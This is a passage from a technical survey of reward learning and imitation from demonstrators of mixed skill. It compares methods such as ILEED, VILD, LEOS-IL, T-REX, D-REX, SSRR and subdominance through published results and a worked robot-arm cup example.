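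IRLEED's predecessor clones actions instead of inferring a reward. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that a demonstrator follows the optimal policy part of the time and otherwise acts at random:

P_i(action) = ρ × P_optimal(action) + (1 − ρ) ÷ number of actions

The expertise ρ lies between 0 and 1 and can vary from state to state, because ILEED learns which skills each state requires and how much of each skill each demonstrator has. This lets it combine demonstrators with different strengths. In one test, three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The best of them averaged 0.44 over the three tasks, and ILEED averaged 0.70. When all three demonstrators were expert at everything, ILEED scored 0.89 against their 0.94, so modelling skill slightly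 lowers performance when demonstrators don't differ in skill.

IRLEED lacks this flexibility because it gives each person a single precision everywhere. But it can represent someone who reliably pursues a slightly wrong goal, while ILEED can only model that behavior as randomness. IRLEED also accounts for where actions lead. In the lander results above, ILEED matched or beat IQ-Learn when the demonstrators were accurate but imprecise, and fell behind the best demonstrator whenever accuracy was low.

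Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on human data from robomimic's nut-fitting task, Square. Across seven combinations of operators, it succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the clone with memory. Both methods scored 78.0% with all six operators, whose skills differ most. ILEED gained about 7 points with only the experienced pair and 7 with only the inexperienced pair, whose skills differ less. Each figure averages three training runs, so some of this pattern may be chance, but these results are only weak evidence that ILEED works by separating good operators from bad ones.

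ILEED's skill estimates were in the right order in a chess test. Using endgames by players in five rating groups, it estimated expertise of 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.933 and 0.933, from the weakest group to the strongest. The data identified the group that made each move but did not include ratings or game results.

Like IRLEED, ILEED does not always have a unique solution. Suppose an expert (ρ = 1) follows an optimal policy that picks action A over action B 80% of the time, and a half-skilled person (ρ = 0.5) picks A 65% of the time. A policy that always picks A fits their behavior equally well if the expert's ρ is 0.6 and the half-skilled person's is 0.3. This ambiguity is usually harmless, since A is the more likely action and the expert ranks higher in both versions. Beliaev and colleagues prove that it disappears if the skills each state requires are known in advance and overlap enough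 between states.

The third method in this family, VILD, does learn a reward. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, suppose that everybody intends the optimal action but carries it out imperfectly. The recorded action is the intended one plus random noise, and each person has their own amount of noise:

recorded action = intended action + noise, where the noise has variance C_i

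A small C_i means high expertise. The intended actions aren't recorded, so training requires summing over every action the person might have meant, which is impractical for a robot with many joints. VILD therefore trains an extra network to estimate the intended action from the recorded one. The estimate stays close to the recorded action if the person is precise, and moves towards an action with a high learned reward if they are not. A penalty on large variances prevents the method from treating everything as noise.

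VILD also changes how much each person counts when it updates the reward. It samples people in proportion to 1 ÷ C_i, then gives the precise ones less weight to correct for sampling them too often, but doesn't give the imprecise ones more weight to correct for sampling them too rarely. As a result, nobody counts for more than an equal share, and imprecise people count for less.

*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, tested the method on simulated bodies with ten demonstrators, all the same expert program with different amounts of noise. With the new sampling, VILD scored 3,719 on the four-legged "ant", while the best standard method scored 1,417. On a simulated humanoid, the sampling lowered VILD's score from 4,840 to 3,781, below the best standard method's 4,274. The estimated noise levels ranked the demonstrators correctly but were less accurate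 for the worst of them.

Human errors tend to grow with the size of the movement, but VILD's noise model leaves this out. When Tangkaratt and colleagues gave the demonstrators such errors, VILD without the new sampling lost 25% to 42% of its score, depending on the body. With the new sampling, it lost at most 10% on three bodies and improved on the humanoid. A rough estimate of each demonstrator's precision seems to be enough for choosing whom to learn from, even when the noise model is wrong.

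VILD has no counterpart to IRLEED's reward bias, so someone who skilfully pursues a different goal looks like someone with shaky hands. It also has to run trials in the environment, which IRLEED can avoid. But Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest a simple fallback for datasets that do not record who made each demonstration: treat every recording as the work of a separate person, as the cup calculation above did. This works less well when recordings are short, because the program then has little evidence about each "person".

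### Scoring actions by guessing who took them

ILEED and VILD both assume that bad actions are random, but a real beginner may make the same detour every time. Pan and colleagues drop this assumption in their method, LEOS-IL. In their model, all demonstrators draw on the same two policies, one optimal and one not, and differ only in how often they use each. The non-optimal policy can be anything. Demonstrator i's expertise α_i is the fraction of their state-action pairs that come from the optimal policy.

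Under this assumption, knowing who took an action is evidence about its quality, since skilled people supply more of the good actions. LEOS-IL starts with a network that gives every state-action pair a score f between 0 and 1, the probability that the pair is optimal. Nobody has labelled any pairs, so the program cannot check the scores directly. It converts them into a guess at who took the action, which it can check. With the settings that Pan and colleagues used, and equal amounts of data from everyone, the conversion is

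P(demonstrator i) ∝ α_i × f + (1 − α_i) × (1 − f)

If two demonstrators have expertise of 0.9 and 0.3, an action that is certainly optimal (f = 1) came from the better one with probability 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. For an action that is certainly not optimal (f = 0), that probability is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. So if three quarters of the recordings of an action come from the better demonstrator, training pushes f for that action towards 1.

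The conversion needs the expertise levels, which the program does not know either. It guesses them at random and then alternates between two steps:

1. Train the scores so that the converted guesses match who really took each action.
2. Set each person's expertise to the fraction of their actions that score above 0.5.

Sometimes this ends with nearly the same estimated expertise for every demonstrator, which means the program has failed to separate good from bad, so it starts again from a new random guess. One start was enough when the demonstrators differed widely, but when they were all poor and similar, it took an average of between 3 and 10 starts, depending on the task.

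Even a perfect fit only separates the actions into two groups, without showing which group is good. Replacing every score f by 1 − f and every expertise α by 1 − α leaves the formula's predictions about who did what unchanged. This is a mild form of the general impossibility of inferring both aims and errors from behaviour. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to judge five state-action pairs, and swap the two groups' labels if most of the five were labelled wrongly. In a test on the ant, asking about one pair worked about as well, because the actions were nearly always grouped correctly.

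In a further stage, the program practises in the simulator with the score as its reward. The network keeps learning during this practice, treating the program's own attempts as not optimal and repeatedly selecting the highest-scoring part of the demonstrations as examples of good behaviour.

The experiments used six demonstrators per task, each mixing actions from a fully trained program with actions from an early version of it. Their expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other, so nine actions in ten were bad in the second test. The five competing methods in the table, which include ILEED and adversarial imitation, had no quality labels.

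| Task | Fully trained program | Best rival, 0.1–0.9 | LEOS-IL, 0.1–0.9 | Best rival, 0.05–0.15 | LEOS-IL, 0.05–0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 1,473 | 5,932 |
| Half-cheetah | 15,948 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 3,976 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 116 | 305 | 49 | 195 |
| Walker | 5,639 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 1,140 | 2,962 |

The early version scored 1,266 on the ant and 4,030 on the half-cheetah, so the competing methods did little better than the bad policy on those two tasks. In the test with widely varying expertise, LEOS-IL beat adversarial imitation trained only on the optimal actions on every task except the half-cheetah. In the test with uniformly poor demonstrators, LEOS-IL beat it only on the ant.

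Nearly all the labelling errors already described for uniformly poor demonstrators were bad actions labelled as good. For the walker, the first stage estimated these demonstrators' expertise at 0.18 to 0.29, though it ranked the six of them correctly. After the practice stage refined the labels, at least 88% of the actions that LEOS-IL labelled good on each task were actually good.

That cleaning requires the user to set what fraction of the data to treat as good. Pan and colleagues used the true fraction, which a user would not normally know. On the ant, where a tenth of the actions were optimal, setting the fraction to 5% made almost no difference. Setting it to 15% cut the score from 5,932 to 3,663, and setting it to 20% cut it to 1,757. A low guess is therefore safer than a high one.

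All the data were simulated, and they fit the assumption of two shared policies exactly. Six real beginners are likely to have different bad habits. The method would also struggle with two skilled people who have different aims. If one operator hurries the cup to waiting guests and another protects the white carpet, the program can easily guess who took each action, and it will label one operator's style good and the other's bad based on a few answers from an expert.

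### When biases are free to explain everything

IRLEED's bias term allows for demonstrators with slightly different aims, but it makes the shared weights hard to determine. In the gradients listed above, the gradient for the shared weights is the sum of the gradients for the biases. Once the biases fit every demonstrator, their gradients are all zero, so the gradient for the shared weights is zero too and training stops changing them.

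Suppose that a fast cup operator acts as though time had a weight of 0.7 and a careful one as though it had a weight of 0.3, with the rest on jerkiness. The likelihood depends only on the sum of the shared weight and each person's bias, so these three accounts fit equally well:

| Shared weight on time | Fast operator's bias | Careful operator's bias | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.4 | 0 | (6.1, 2.6) |
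| 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 | (4, 4) |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.4 | (2.6, 6.1) |

The learner acts on the shared weights alone, so the choice between the rows determines what the arm does. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true shared reward is always among the best fits, given enough data from people whose behavior matches the model, but they cannot guarantee that IRLEED will find it. They point out that the program could even learn a shared reward of zero and a separate reward for each person.

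Their remedy is a penalty on the squares of the biases, which favours accounts in which people differ little from the shared reward. In the table it picks the middle row. (The weights need a fixed scale, such as adding up to 1. Otherwise the program can double every precision and halve all the weights and biases, which leaves the likelihood unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter.)

If the penalty is light, the shared weights are the plain average of the weights that people seem to act on. This is reasonable when people's preferences scatter around a common one, as they do for the teachers in Noothigattu and colleagues' work, but averaging cannot remove a bias that everyone has.

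It can also undo the benefit of the precision term. Under the same noise model, the four cup operators seem to put weights of 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.19 on time. The 0.19 belongs to the poor operator, whose slowness the model now attributes to a preference for smoothness. The plain average is 0.42 and leads to (4.7, 3.4), which is slower than the fastest good operator. Without biases, the answer was (4.27, 3.75), which was better because the model could attribute the wasted time only to unreliability. A heavy penalty gets close to that answer. But if the operators' aims really do differ, a heavy penalty will treat real differences as carelessness, and the recordings are not enough to tell which case applies.

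### Consistency mistaken for skill

VILD assigns the highest skill to demonstrators whose actions vary least around its estimate of the actions they intended. A skilled operator usually varies little, but so does a beginner who keeps repeating one bad routine.

Suppose that one skilled operator gave the three good cup recordings, with times of 4.5, 5 and 5.5. Another person gave the poor demonstration three times, with times that varied by only about 0.1 around 21. To keep the arithmetic short, consider only the times, and assume that both people aimed for the same time and missed it by random amounts, each with their own typical error. For the best-fitting errors, the likelihood is proportional to

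1 ÷ (skilled operator's error × poor operator's error)³

| Shared target | Skilled operator's typical error | Poor operator's typical error | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 16 | 1 |
| 21 | 16 | 0.1 | 68 |

Under either account, one of the two people is off target by about 16, so that distance cancels out. The fit then depends on the spread of each person's own recordings and favors whoever varies less. The model therefore estimates that everyone was aiming for a time of 21 and that the skilled operator is very bad at hitting it. If the poor operator had given ten recordings instead of three, the wrong account would have been more likely than the right one by a factor of about 10¹⁷. More data makes this worse, and likelihood methods in general can keep a constant error however large the dataset grows.

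Repeated poor recordings are less likely to distort IRLEED's skill estimates when the reward has only a few known features. IRLEED estimates each person's precision from how far their cost lies above the lowest achievable cost. No weights on time and jerkiness make (21, 5) a good choice, however often it is repeated. With ten poor recordings, the estimated precision is 0.28 for the poor operator and 1.15 for the skilled one. The number of poor recordings still affects the learned behaviour, because each one shifts it slightly. The result is (6.2, 2.6), which is slower than all three good recordings but faster than the (7.4, 2.1) learned by MaxEnt IRL.

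This protection weakens when a neural network replaces the features, as in most of IRLEED's experiments. A flexible enough network can assign the highest reward to moving the cup in exactly 21 units of time, which makes the consistent beginner look like an expert again.

How often this happens depends on who made the recordings. The inexperienced robomimic operators were also less consistent, and among people like them consistency is a fair sign of skill. The risk is greater with a scripted controller, or with a trainee who follows a checklist while the expert adapts to each situation. LEOS-IL is less exposed because an expert decides which group of actions is good. The other methods can get the same safeguard with little effort if someone watches a few recordings from the demonstrator with the highest estimated skill before using the learned reward.

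## Ranking demonstrations and extrapolating beyond them

People often find it easier to pick the better of two recordings than to score either one. CAIL used a few such judgements to decide how much to trust each recording, but it still learned by imitating the trusted ones. Another family of methods trains the reward directly on the comparisons. None of the recordings has to be close to optimal, because the reward only has to be higher for the better recording in each pair. If the reward stays accurate for behaviour better than any in the dataset, a learner that maximises it can outperform every demonstrator.

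### Training a reward on comparisons

The best-known of these methods is T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. A neural network gives each state a reward, and adding these up over a recording gives its total, R. For two recordings A and B, the model is

P(B is better than A) = exp(R(B)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

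This again assumes noisy rationality, but in the person who ranks the recordings rather than the person who made them. Training minimises the sum of −log P over all the ranked pairs.

When the reward is a weighted sum of cost features, each pair pushes the weight on feature k up by an amount proportional to

(1 − P) × (f_k of the worse recording − f_k of the better one)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct order. Once the model is confident about a pair, 1 − P is close to zero and the pair has almost no further influence. In feature matching, a very bad recording keeps pulling the weights towards an excuse for its faults. In T-REX it pushes them the other way, and only until the model ranks it correctly.

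Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on raw screen images. T-REX therefore cuts thousands of pairs of short snippets out of the recordings and gives each snippet the rank of its recording. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good recording has weak moments. For most video games, Brown and colleagues also required the snippet from the better recording to start no earlier than the one from the worse recording. This builds in an assumption that later states are worth more.

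An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for a policy that maximises the learned reward. T-REX needs no record of the demonstrators' actions, and needs a simulator only for this last step.

### Results against the best demonstration

For eight Atari games, the demonstrations came from a game-playing program at 12 stages of its training. Brown and colleagues ranked them first by their true scores and then by the votes of online workers, who saw two videos side by side. Six workers judged each pair, and the researchers dropped pairs without a clear winner.

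| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

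T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because each game's result comes from the best of three training runs, chosen using the true score, which a real user would not have.

A program can score highly even when its learned reward is wrong. In Qbert the learned reward matched the true one poorly, but the program happened to find a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong the learned reward favoured long, close games.

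T-REX also did well with two of three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. In the strongest set of half-cheetah demonstrations, the best covered a distance of 90, and T-REX learned to cover 143. With the one-legged hopper, the best demonstration covered 8.0 and T-REX covered 15.8, almost as far as a program trained on the true reward. T-REX failed with the ant, covering only 7 when the best demonstration covered 55. For all three robots, Brown and colleagues added a penalty on large motor forces by hand, which matters for the cup example below.

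Ranking errors did limited damage. When the researchers swapped neighbouring hopper recordings in the ranked list, performance held up until around 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The half-cheetah also did about as well as before when they ranked recordings by when the learning program had made them, assuming later ones were better. Recordings from operators who improve with practice could be ranked the same way, but fatigue would make that ranking unreliable.

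In the one test with human players, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings by novices for each of five games and ranked them by true score. T-REX beat the best novice at Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 points to the novice's 4,210. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had 2,600, and less than half the best novice's score in Ms Pacman. Those two games involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives, which is also where comparisons go wrong in the cup example.

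### Correct comparisons and a violent arm

Suppose that someone ranks each good cup demonstration above the poor one. T-REX learns from the differences between the recordings.

| The poor demonstration compared with | Extra time | Extra jerkiness |
|---|---|---|
| Good, slightly fast | 16.5 | −0.5 |
| Good, balanced | 16 | 0 |
| Good, slightly smooth | 15.5 | 0.5 |

All three comparisons show that wasting time is bad, but they contain almost no information about jerkiness. If the weights add up to 1 and neither is negative, the first comparison requires a weight on time above 2.9% and the other two rule out almost nothing, so every weight on time from 3% to 100% fits the ranking. The best behaviours under those weights range from a crawl at (23, 0.7) to a lunge of any speed.

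Which one the arm gets depends on how training moves through that range. When the weights start at zero, the three pairs count equally, and their differences add up to 48 for time and 0 for jerkiness, so at first only the weight on time grows. The weight on jerkiness grows later, and only slightly, because the model gives the third pair's ranking a slightly lower probability than the first's. With long training, the ratio of the time weight to the jerkiness weight approaches the ratio of the differences in the third pair, 15.5 to 0.5, or 31 to 1. The best behaviour under those weights is about (0.72, 22.3). Stopping early or penalising large weights leaves even less weight on jerkiness and makes the arm faster still.

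This arm is four times as jerky as the roughest operator and would soon spill what is in the cup. If time and jerkiness truly matter equally, with weights of ½ each, its penalty is 11.5, compared with 5 for each good demonstration and 13 for the poor one. The learned reward still ranks the poor demonstration below each good one, so checking it against the ranking would not reveal the problem.

The three good demonstrations have equal costs under equal weights, so ranking them against each other adds nothing. Someone forced to choose between them would introduce a preference by accident. But a tie can be useful if the method can learn from it. Training the model to give each side of a tied pair a probability of ½ would force the two weights to be equal, which leads to (4, 4). T-REX discarded the pairs that workers could not rank.

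Another fix is to have the person rank the learner's own behaviour too. Suppose the person watches the violent motion and ranks it below the three good demonstrations. Training on all six comparisons then leads to about (4.3, 3.7), which dominates all four demonstrations. The penalty on motor forces played a similar role in the robot experiments, but it requires an engineer who already knows roughly how much smoothness matters.

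The same weakness appears in larger problems. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that rewards trained on preferences pick up features that merely accompany good behaviour. Irrelevant features, errors in the preferences and missing information about the state all made this worse. Maximising such a reward moved the policy away from the behaviour in the reward's training data and into states where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. These methods are attractive because they extrapolate beyond the demonstrations, but doing so also takes them into situations where nobody has checked the reward.

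### Making the rankings automatically

A dataset may come with no rankings and nobody available to make them. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed D-REX, which manufactures its own:

1. Train a behavioural clone on all the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone many times, replacing a fraction η of its actions with random ones, for several values of η between 0 and 1.
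3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Train a T-REX reward on these rankings and maximise it.

The method assumes that the clone is better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as η rises. It therefore treats features that become more common with noise as bad and those that become rarer as good.

One argument for generating many comparisons is that each one rules out some of the possible weights. Brown and colleagues estimate that a random comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven would remove 99%. This estimate depends heavily on the comparisons being random. Three random comparisons would remove about 88% of the wrong weights, but the three in the cup ranking above remove only 3% of the range, because all three concern the same wasted time.

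Brown and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator:

best possible return − demonstrations' average return > feature error + 2 × reward error ÷ (1 − γ)

The feature error is the largest difference between the learned and optimal policies' discounted totals for any one feature. The reward error is the largest difference between the learned and true rewards in any state. γ is the discount factor, and the absolute values of the learned weights sum to at most 1. The right-hand side limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimal one. If that limit is smaller than the demonstrators' own shortfall, the learner must do better than they did.

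Small reward errors add up over a long task. With γ at 0.95, an error of 0.01 in each state adds 0.4 to the right-hand side, and with γ at 0.99 it adds 2. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward. Meeting it also guarantees only that the learned policy beats the average demonstration. With equal weights of ½, the best cup behaviour beats the average of the three good recordings by 1 and the average of all four by 3, so adding the poor recording makes the condition easier to meet but weakens the guarantee.

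D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It raised the half-cheetah's return from 188 to 973 and the Beam Rider score from 2,216 to 7,220. These results are again the best of three runs. Part of the gain in some games came from staying alive. A program rewarded with one point for every time step also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Qbert. In Enduro and Seaquest, where doing nothing can prolong the game, that program scored 0 and 1, while D-REX scored 248 and 801.

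In the Atari version, the learned reward often included a small bonus for each moment that passed, whatever the program did, and the program sometimes stayed at the start screen, accumulating this bonus. To address this, Brown and colleagues added recordings in which the player did nothing and ranked them last.

### Fitting a curve to the noise

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what this loses. Take three runs with total rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, ranked in that order, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. Raising r₂ makes the model surer that the second run beats the third but less sure that the first beats the second. The two effects balance at

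r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) ÷ 2

The noise levels do not appear in the result. Runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise get the same spacing as runs with 0%, 50% and 100%. (A network that has to score many runs with one reward function has less freedom than this, but the loss still pulls it towards equal spacing.)

Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in ten games and robot tasks and found that performance usually follows an S-shaped curve:

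performance = c ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (η − x₀))) + y₀

The four constants set the curve's height, steepness and position. This curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% for D-REX's assumption.

Their method, SSRR, uses the curve in three phases. First, it runs adversarial IRL, which CAIL also uses, to learn an initial reward and a policy from the demonstrations. Second, it adds noise to that policy, scores the resulting runs with the initial reward, and fits the S-curve to the scores, which smooths out erratic ones. Third, it trains a new reward so that each run's total matches the height of the curve at that run's noise level. A variant of the first phase, Noisy-AIRL, adds noise while learning the initial reward, so that the reward is trained on some of the clumsy behaviour it will have to score.

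The table shows the correlation between learned and true reward when each method trains on noisy runs from three different sources.

| Robot | Source of the noisy runs | D-REX's loss | SSRR's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Clone | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| | Adversarial IRL | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | Noisy-AIRL | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | Clone | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| | Adversarial IRL | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| | Noisy-AIRL | 0.88 | 0.94 |
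| Ant | Clone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| | Adversarial IRL | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| | Noisy-AIRL | 0.20 | 0.97 |

On the hopper, the choice of which policy to add noise to mattered far more than the choice of loss, and neither method learned anything useful from the cloned policy. On the ant, the curve made a large difference, but only when the runs came from the better source.

Policies trained on SSRR's reward earned roughly 2.6 to 3.3 times the best demonstration's return. To get these figures, Chen and colleagues trained five rewards per robot and kept the one that correlated best with the true reward, which is possible only when the true reward is known. They also taught a real robot arm a table-tennis stroke from five weak demonstrations. The arm succeeded 75% of the time, and its successful shots were 32% faster than the demonstrations.

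These tests provide little evidence about mixed quality, because the demonstrations were all similarly poor. The ten ant demonstrations had an average return of 1,157 and a best return of 1,202. D-REX's demonstrations were also similar to each other, since those for each task came from a single half-trained program.

### When the clone learned from mostly poor data

D-REX's own theory shows one reason why a poor clone is a bad starting point. If the clone picks the right action with probability β, and there are many actions to choose from, then

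share of wrong actions ≈ 1 − β × (1 − η)

As the noise increases, the share of mistakes climbs from 10% to 100% for a good clone with β = 0.9, but only from 80% to 100% for one with β = 0.2. The weaker clone's noisiest runs are hardly worse than its cleanest, so chance decides many of the rankings. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, add that noise does more harm at critical moments, and that noisy runs may cover only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

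Systematic faults in the clone are a more serious problem. If the clone has copied the operators' pause halfway across the table, random actions interrupt that pause. The runs with the least noise therefore contain the most pausing, and D-REX learns to reward it.

The cup data would probably produce this kind of error, since 58% of the time steps come from the poor recording. Suppose the clone behaves like the poor operator, at (21, 5), and two levels of noise move it to the invented points (22, 12) and (23, 20). Noise adds a lot of jerkiness but little time, and nothing in these runs shows that the clone was already too slow. The reward learned from these rankings therefore puts more weight on jerkiness than on time, the opposite of the reward learned from a person's rankings. With long training, the weights on time and jerkiness approach a ratio of 1 to 7, and the arm takes about 10.6 units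 of time, nearly twice as long as the slowest good operator.

SSRR can make the same error because its first reward comes from imitating the same poor data. The S-curve can remove random scatter from that reward's scores, but if the reward favours slowness, the smoothed scores will too. Noisy-AIRL makes the reward more reliable on unfamiliar states, but it still imitates the same demonstrations. For a dataset like the cup's, it would be safer to identify the good recordings before cloning anything, and a person doing that might as well rank them directly.

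### Ranked and preferred data since 2025

Recent work keeps the pairwise likelihood but changes other parts of the method. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) train a T-REX reward on ranked recordings, use it to label the whole dataset, and then learn a policy from the labelled data without interacting with the environment. Policy training favors high predicted reward and penalizes departures from the recorded actions. On the cup data, such a penalty would discourage the arm's violent motion but also limit how far it could improve on the operators.

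On 12 datasets of simulated robots, several of mixed quality, learning from rankings scored an average of 80 to 82 when the same share of recordings was ranked in every dataset. Learning from the true reward averaged 83, and plain cloning averaged 49. The published average for learning from rankings is higher, at 85, because it uses whichever share worked best for each dataset. Ranking a random 5% of the recordings did as well as ranking them all. The rankings came from the true returns, so the experiment doesn't show how well hurried human raters would do.

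Comparisons can also be combined with other kinds of feedback. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which learns one reward from both preferences and ranked demonstrations, including demonstrations of what not to do. It did better than existing methods when feedback was scarce, and mixing types of feedback often helped.

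Learned rewards of any kind can still fail where the data has gaps. *Supervised Reward Inference*, whose method learns from examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, reports that the method's failures came largely from regions the data did not cover. In those regions, the method sometimes inferred rewards that a policy could exploit without doing the task.

One response is to collect far more varied data. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, many of them failures. From expert recordings, the model learns to predict how far the task has progressed in each frame. It also learns to judge which of two recordings better follows an instruction. A program assembles these pairs without human raters, matching a success with a failure, the right task with the wrong one, or a video with a version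 that runs partly backwards. The model was 32% better than earlier ones at telling successful from suboptimal attempts, and robots that learned with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative.

These automatic comparisons need recordings that differ in outcome or final progress. All four cup operators finished the task, so the program would have no basis for ranking them. Liang and colleagues also cut every recording to eight frames to keep the model from using length as a proxy for quality, but length is the only flaw in the poor operator's recording.

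## Aiming to beat every demonstration

The behaviour (4, 4) dominates all four cup recordings, so we know it is better than any of them without having to rank them. In 2022 Ziebart and colleagues built a method on this idea. It looks for cost weights whose best behaviour Pareto dominates as many demonstrations as possible, preferably by a clear margin. The method needs no scores, rankings or record of who made each demonstration. It does need a list of cost features, and it relies on the outside assumption that less of each is better.

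### What dominance guarantees

Suppose the learner's behaviour has no more of any cost feature than a demonstration has. Multiplying both sides by a weight that isn't negative preserves the inequality, and so does adding up the features:

f_k of the learner ≤ f_k of the demonstration, for every feature k

so Σ w_k × f_k of the learner ≤ Σ w_k × f_k of the demonstration

The learner's behaviour therefore has a cost no higher than the demonstration's, whatever the weights are. The weights can stay unknown and can differ between demonstrations. If one operator was hurrying for waiting guests and another was protecting a white carpet, a behaviour that dominates both demonstrations is at least as good as each by that operator's own standard. Feature matching guarantees only equal cost on average, and only if all the operators share one set of weights.

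When the weights are unknown, the learner is guaranteed to do no worse than a demonstration only if it is at least as good on every feature. If it is worse on even one, a person who cared only about that feature would prefer the demonstration.

Beating every demonstration can be impossible when very skilled demonstrators have different aims. No achievable behaviour dominates both (2, 8) and (8, 2), because each lies on the frontier. The guarantee is most useful where a machine can improve on people in every respect at once, for example because its movements are steadier. People seldom outdo each other in every respect. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) observe in *Superhuman Fairness* that when neither decision dominates the other in most pairs of human decisions, very few people can dominate a large share of the rest. The balanced and slightly smooth cup recordings each dominate the poor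 one, but these are the only cases of dominance among the 12 ordered pairs of recordings.

### Subdominance

The dominated share is awkward to optimise directly. It is a count, so most small changes to the weights leave it where it was, and then it jumps. Ziebart and colleagues replace it with subdominance, which measures how far the learner falls short of beating a demonstration by a set margin. On one feature it is

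subdominance_k = max(0, α_k × (f_k of the learner − f_k of the demonstration) + β_k)

The function is a hinge, flat at zero on one side and rising in a straight line with slope α_k on the other. β_k sets the margin. Once the learner beats the demonstration by β_k ÷ α_k on feature k, the subdominance for that feature is zero, and a bigger lead doesn't reduce it further. The total for a demonstration is either the sum of its feature values or the largest of them. The cup calculations below use the sum.

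When β is 1, each feature on which the learner does worse than a demonstration contributes more than 1 to the subdominance. The average subdominance is therefore at least the share of demonstrations that the learner fails to dominate, so lowering the average lowers the maximum possible value of that share.

With α and β both fixed at 1, the two behaviours compared throughout the cup example score as follows.

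| Demonstration | Subdominance of (6.47, 2.47) | Subdominance of (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Good, slightly fast | 2.97 | 0.5 |
| Good, balanced | 2.47 | 0 |
| Good, slightly smooth | 1.97 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7.42 | 1 |

Although (4, 4) dominates all four recordings, its total isn't zero, because it beats the slightly fast recording by only 0.5 on time and the slightly smooth one by only 0.5 on jerkiness. The poor recording contributes nothing in either column, whereas under average suboptimality it was the largest term in the sum.

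Ziebart and colleagues prove that, with the margin β at zero, subdominance is the most by which the learner's cost could exceed the demonstration's if each weight w_k can lie anywhere between 0 and α_k. An opponent choosing those weights would put the full α_k on every feature where the learner is worse, and zero on the others. The opponent chooses new weights for each demonstration, whereas in Syed and Schapire's game it chooses one set to use against the average demonstration. A large win over one operator therefore cannot make up for a loss to another.

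They also split the distance between two behaviours into two parts. Using the slopes α as weights, and again leaving out the margin,

Σ α_k × |f_k of the learner − f_k of the demonstration| = suboptimality + 2 × subdominance

This follows feature by feature from |x| = −x + 2 × max(0, x), where x is the learner's value minus the demonstration's. The distance between (4, 4) and the poor recording is 17 + 1 = 18, all of it suboptimality. The distance between (6.47, 2.47) and the slightly fast recording is about 5, which is a suboptimality of 1.06 plus twice a subdominance of 1.97. Ziebart and colleagues argue that some suboptimality is inherent in demonstrations of varying quality, so there is no reason to train a learner to reduce it. Removing it from the distance leaves subdominance to be minimised.

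### Why the poor recording stops mattering

With α at 1, each extra unit of a feature adds one unit of loss for every recording that the learner has not yet beaten by the full margin on that feature. Near (4, 4) on the frontier, reducing time by one unit adds about one unit of jerkiness, so the minimum loss can be found by counting these recordings for each feature.

If the arm is slightly slower than (4, 4), the times of 4.5 and 5 are within the margin, so two recordings pull it towards speed. Only one, with a jerkiness of 4.5, pulls it towards smoothness, so the arm speeds up. If the arm is slightly faster than (4, 4), one recording pulls it towards speed and three pull it towards smoothness: the slightly smooth one, the balanced one and the poor one. The arm then slows down, so it settles at (4, 4).

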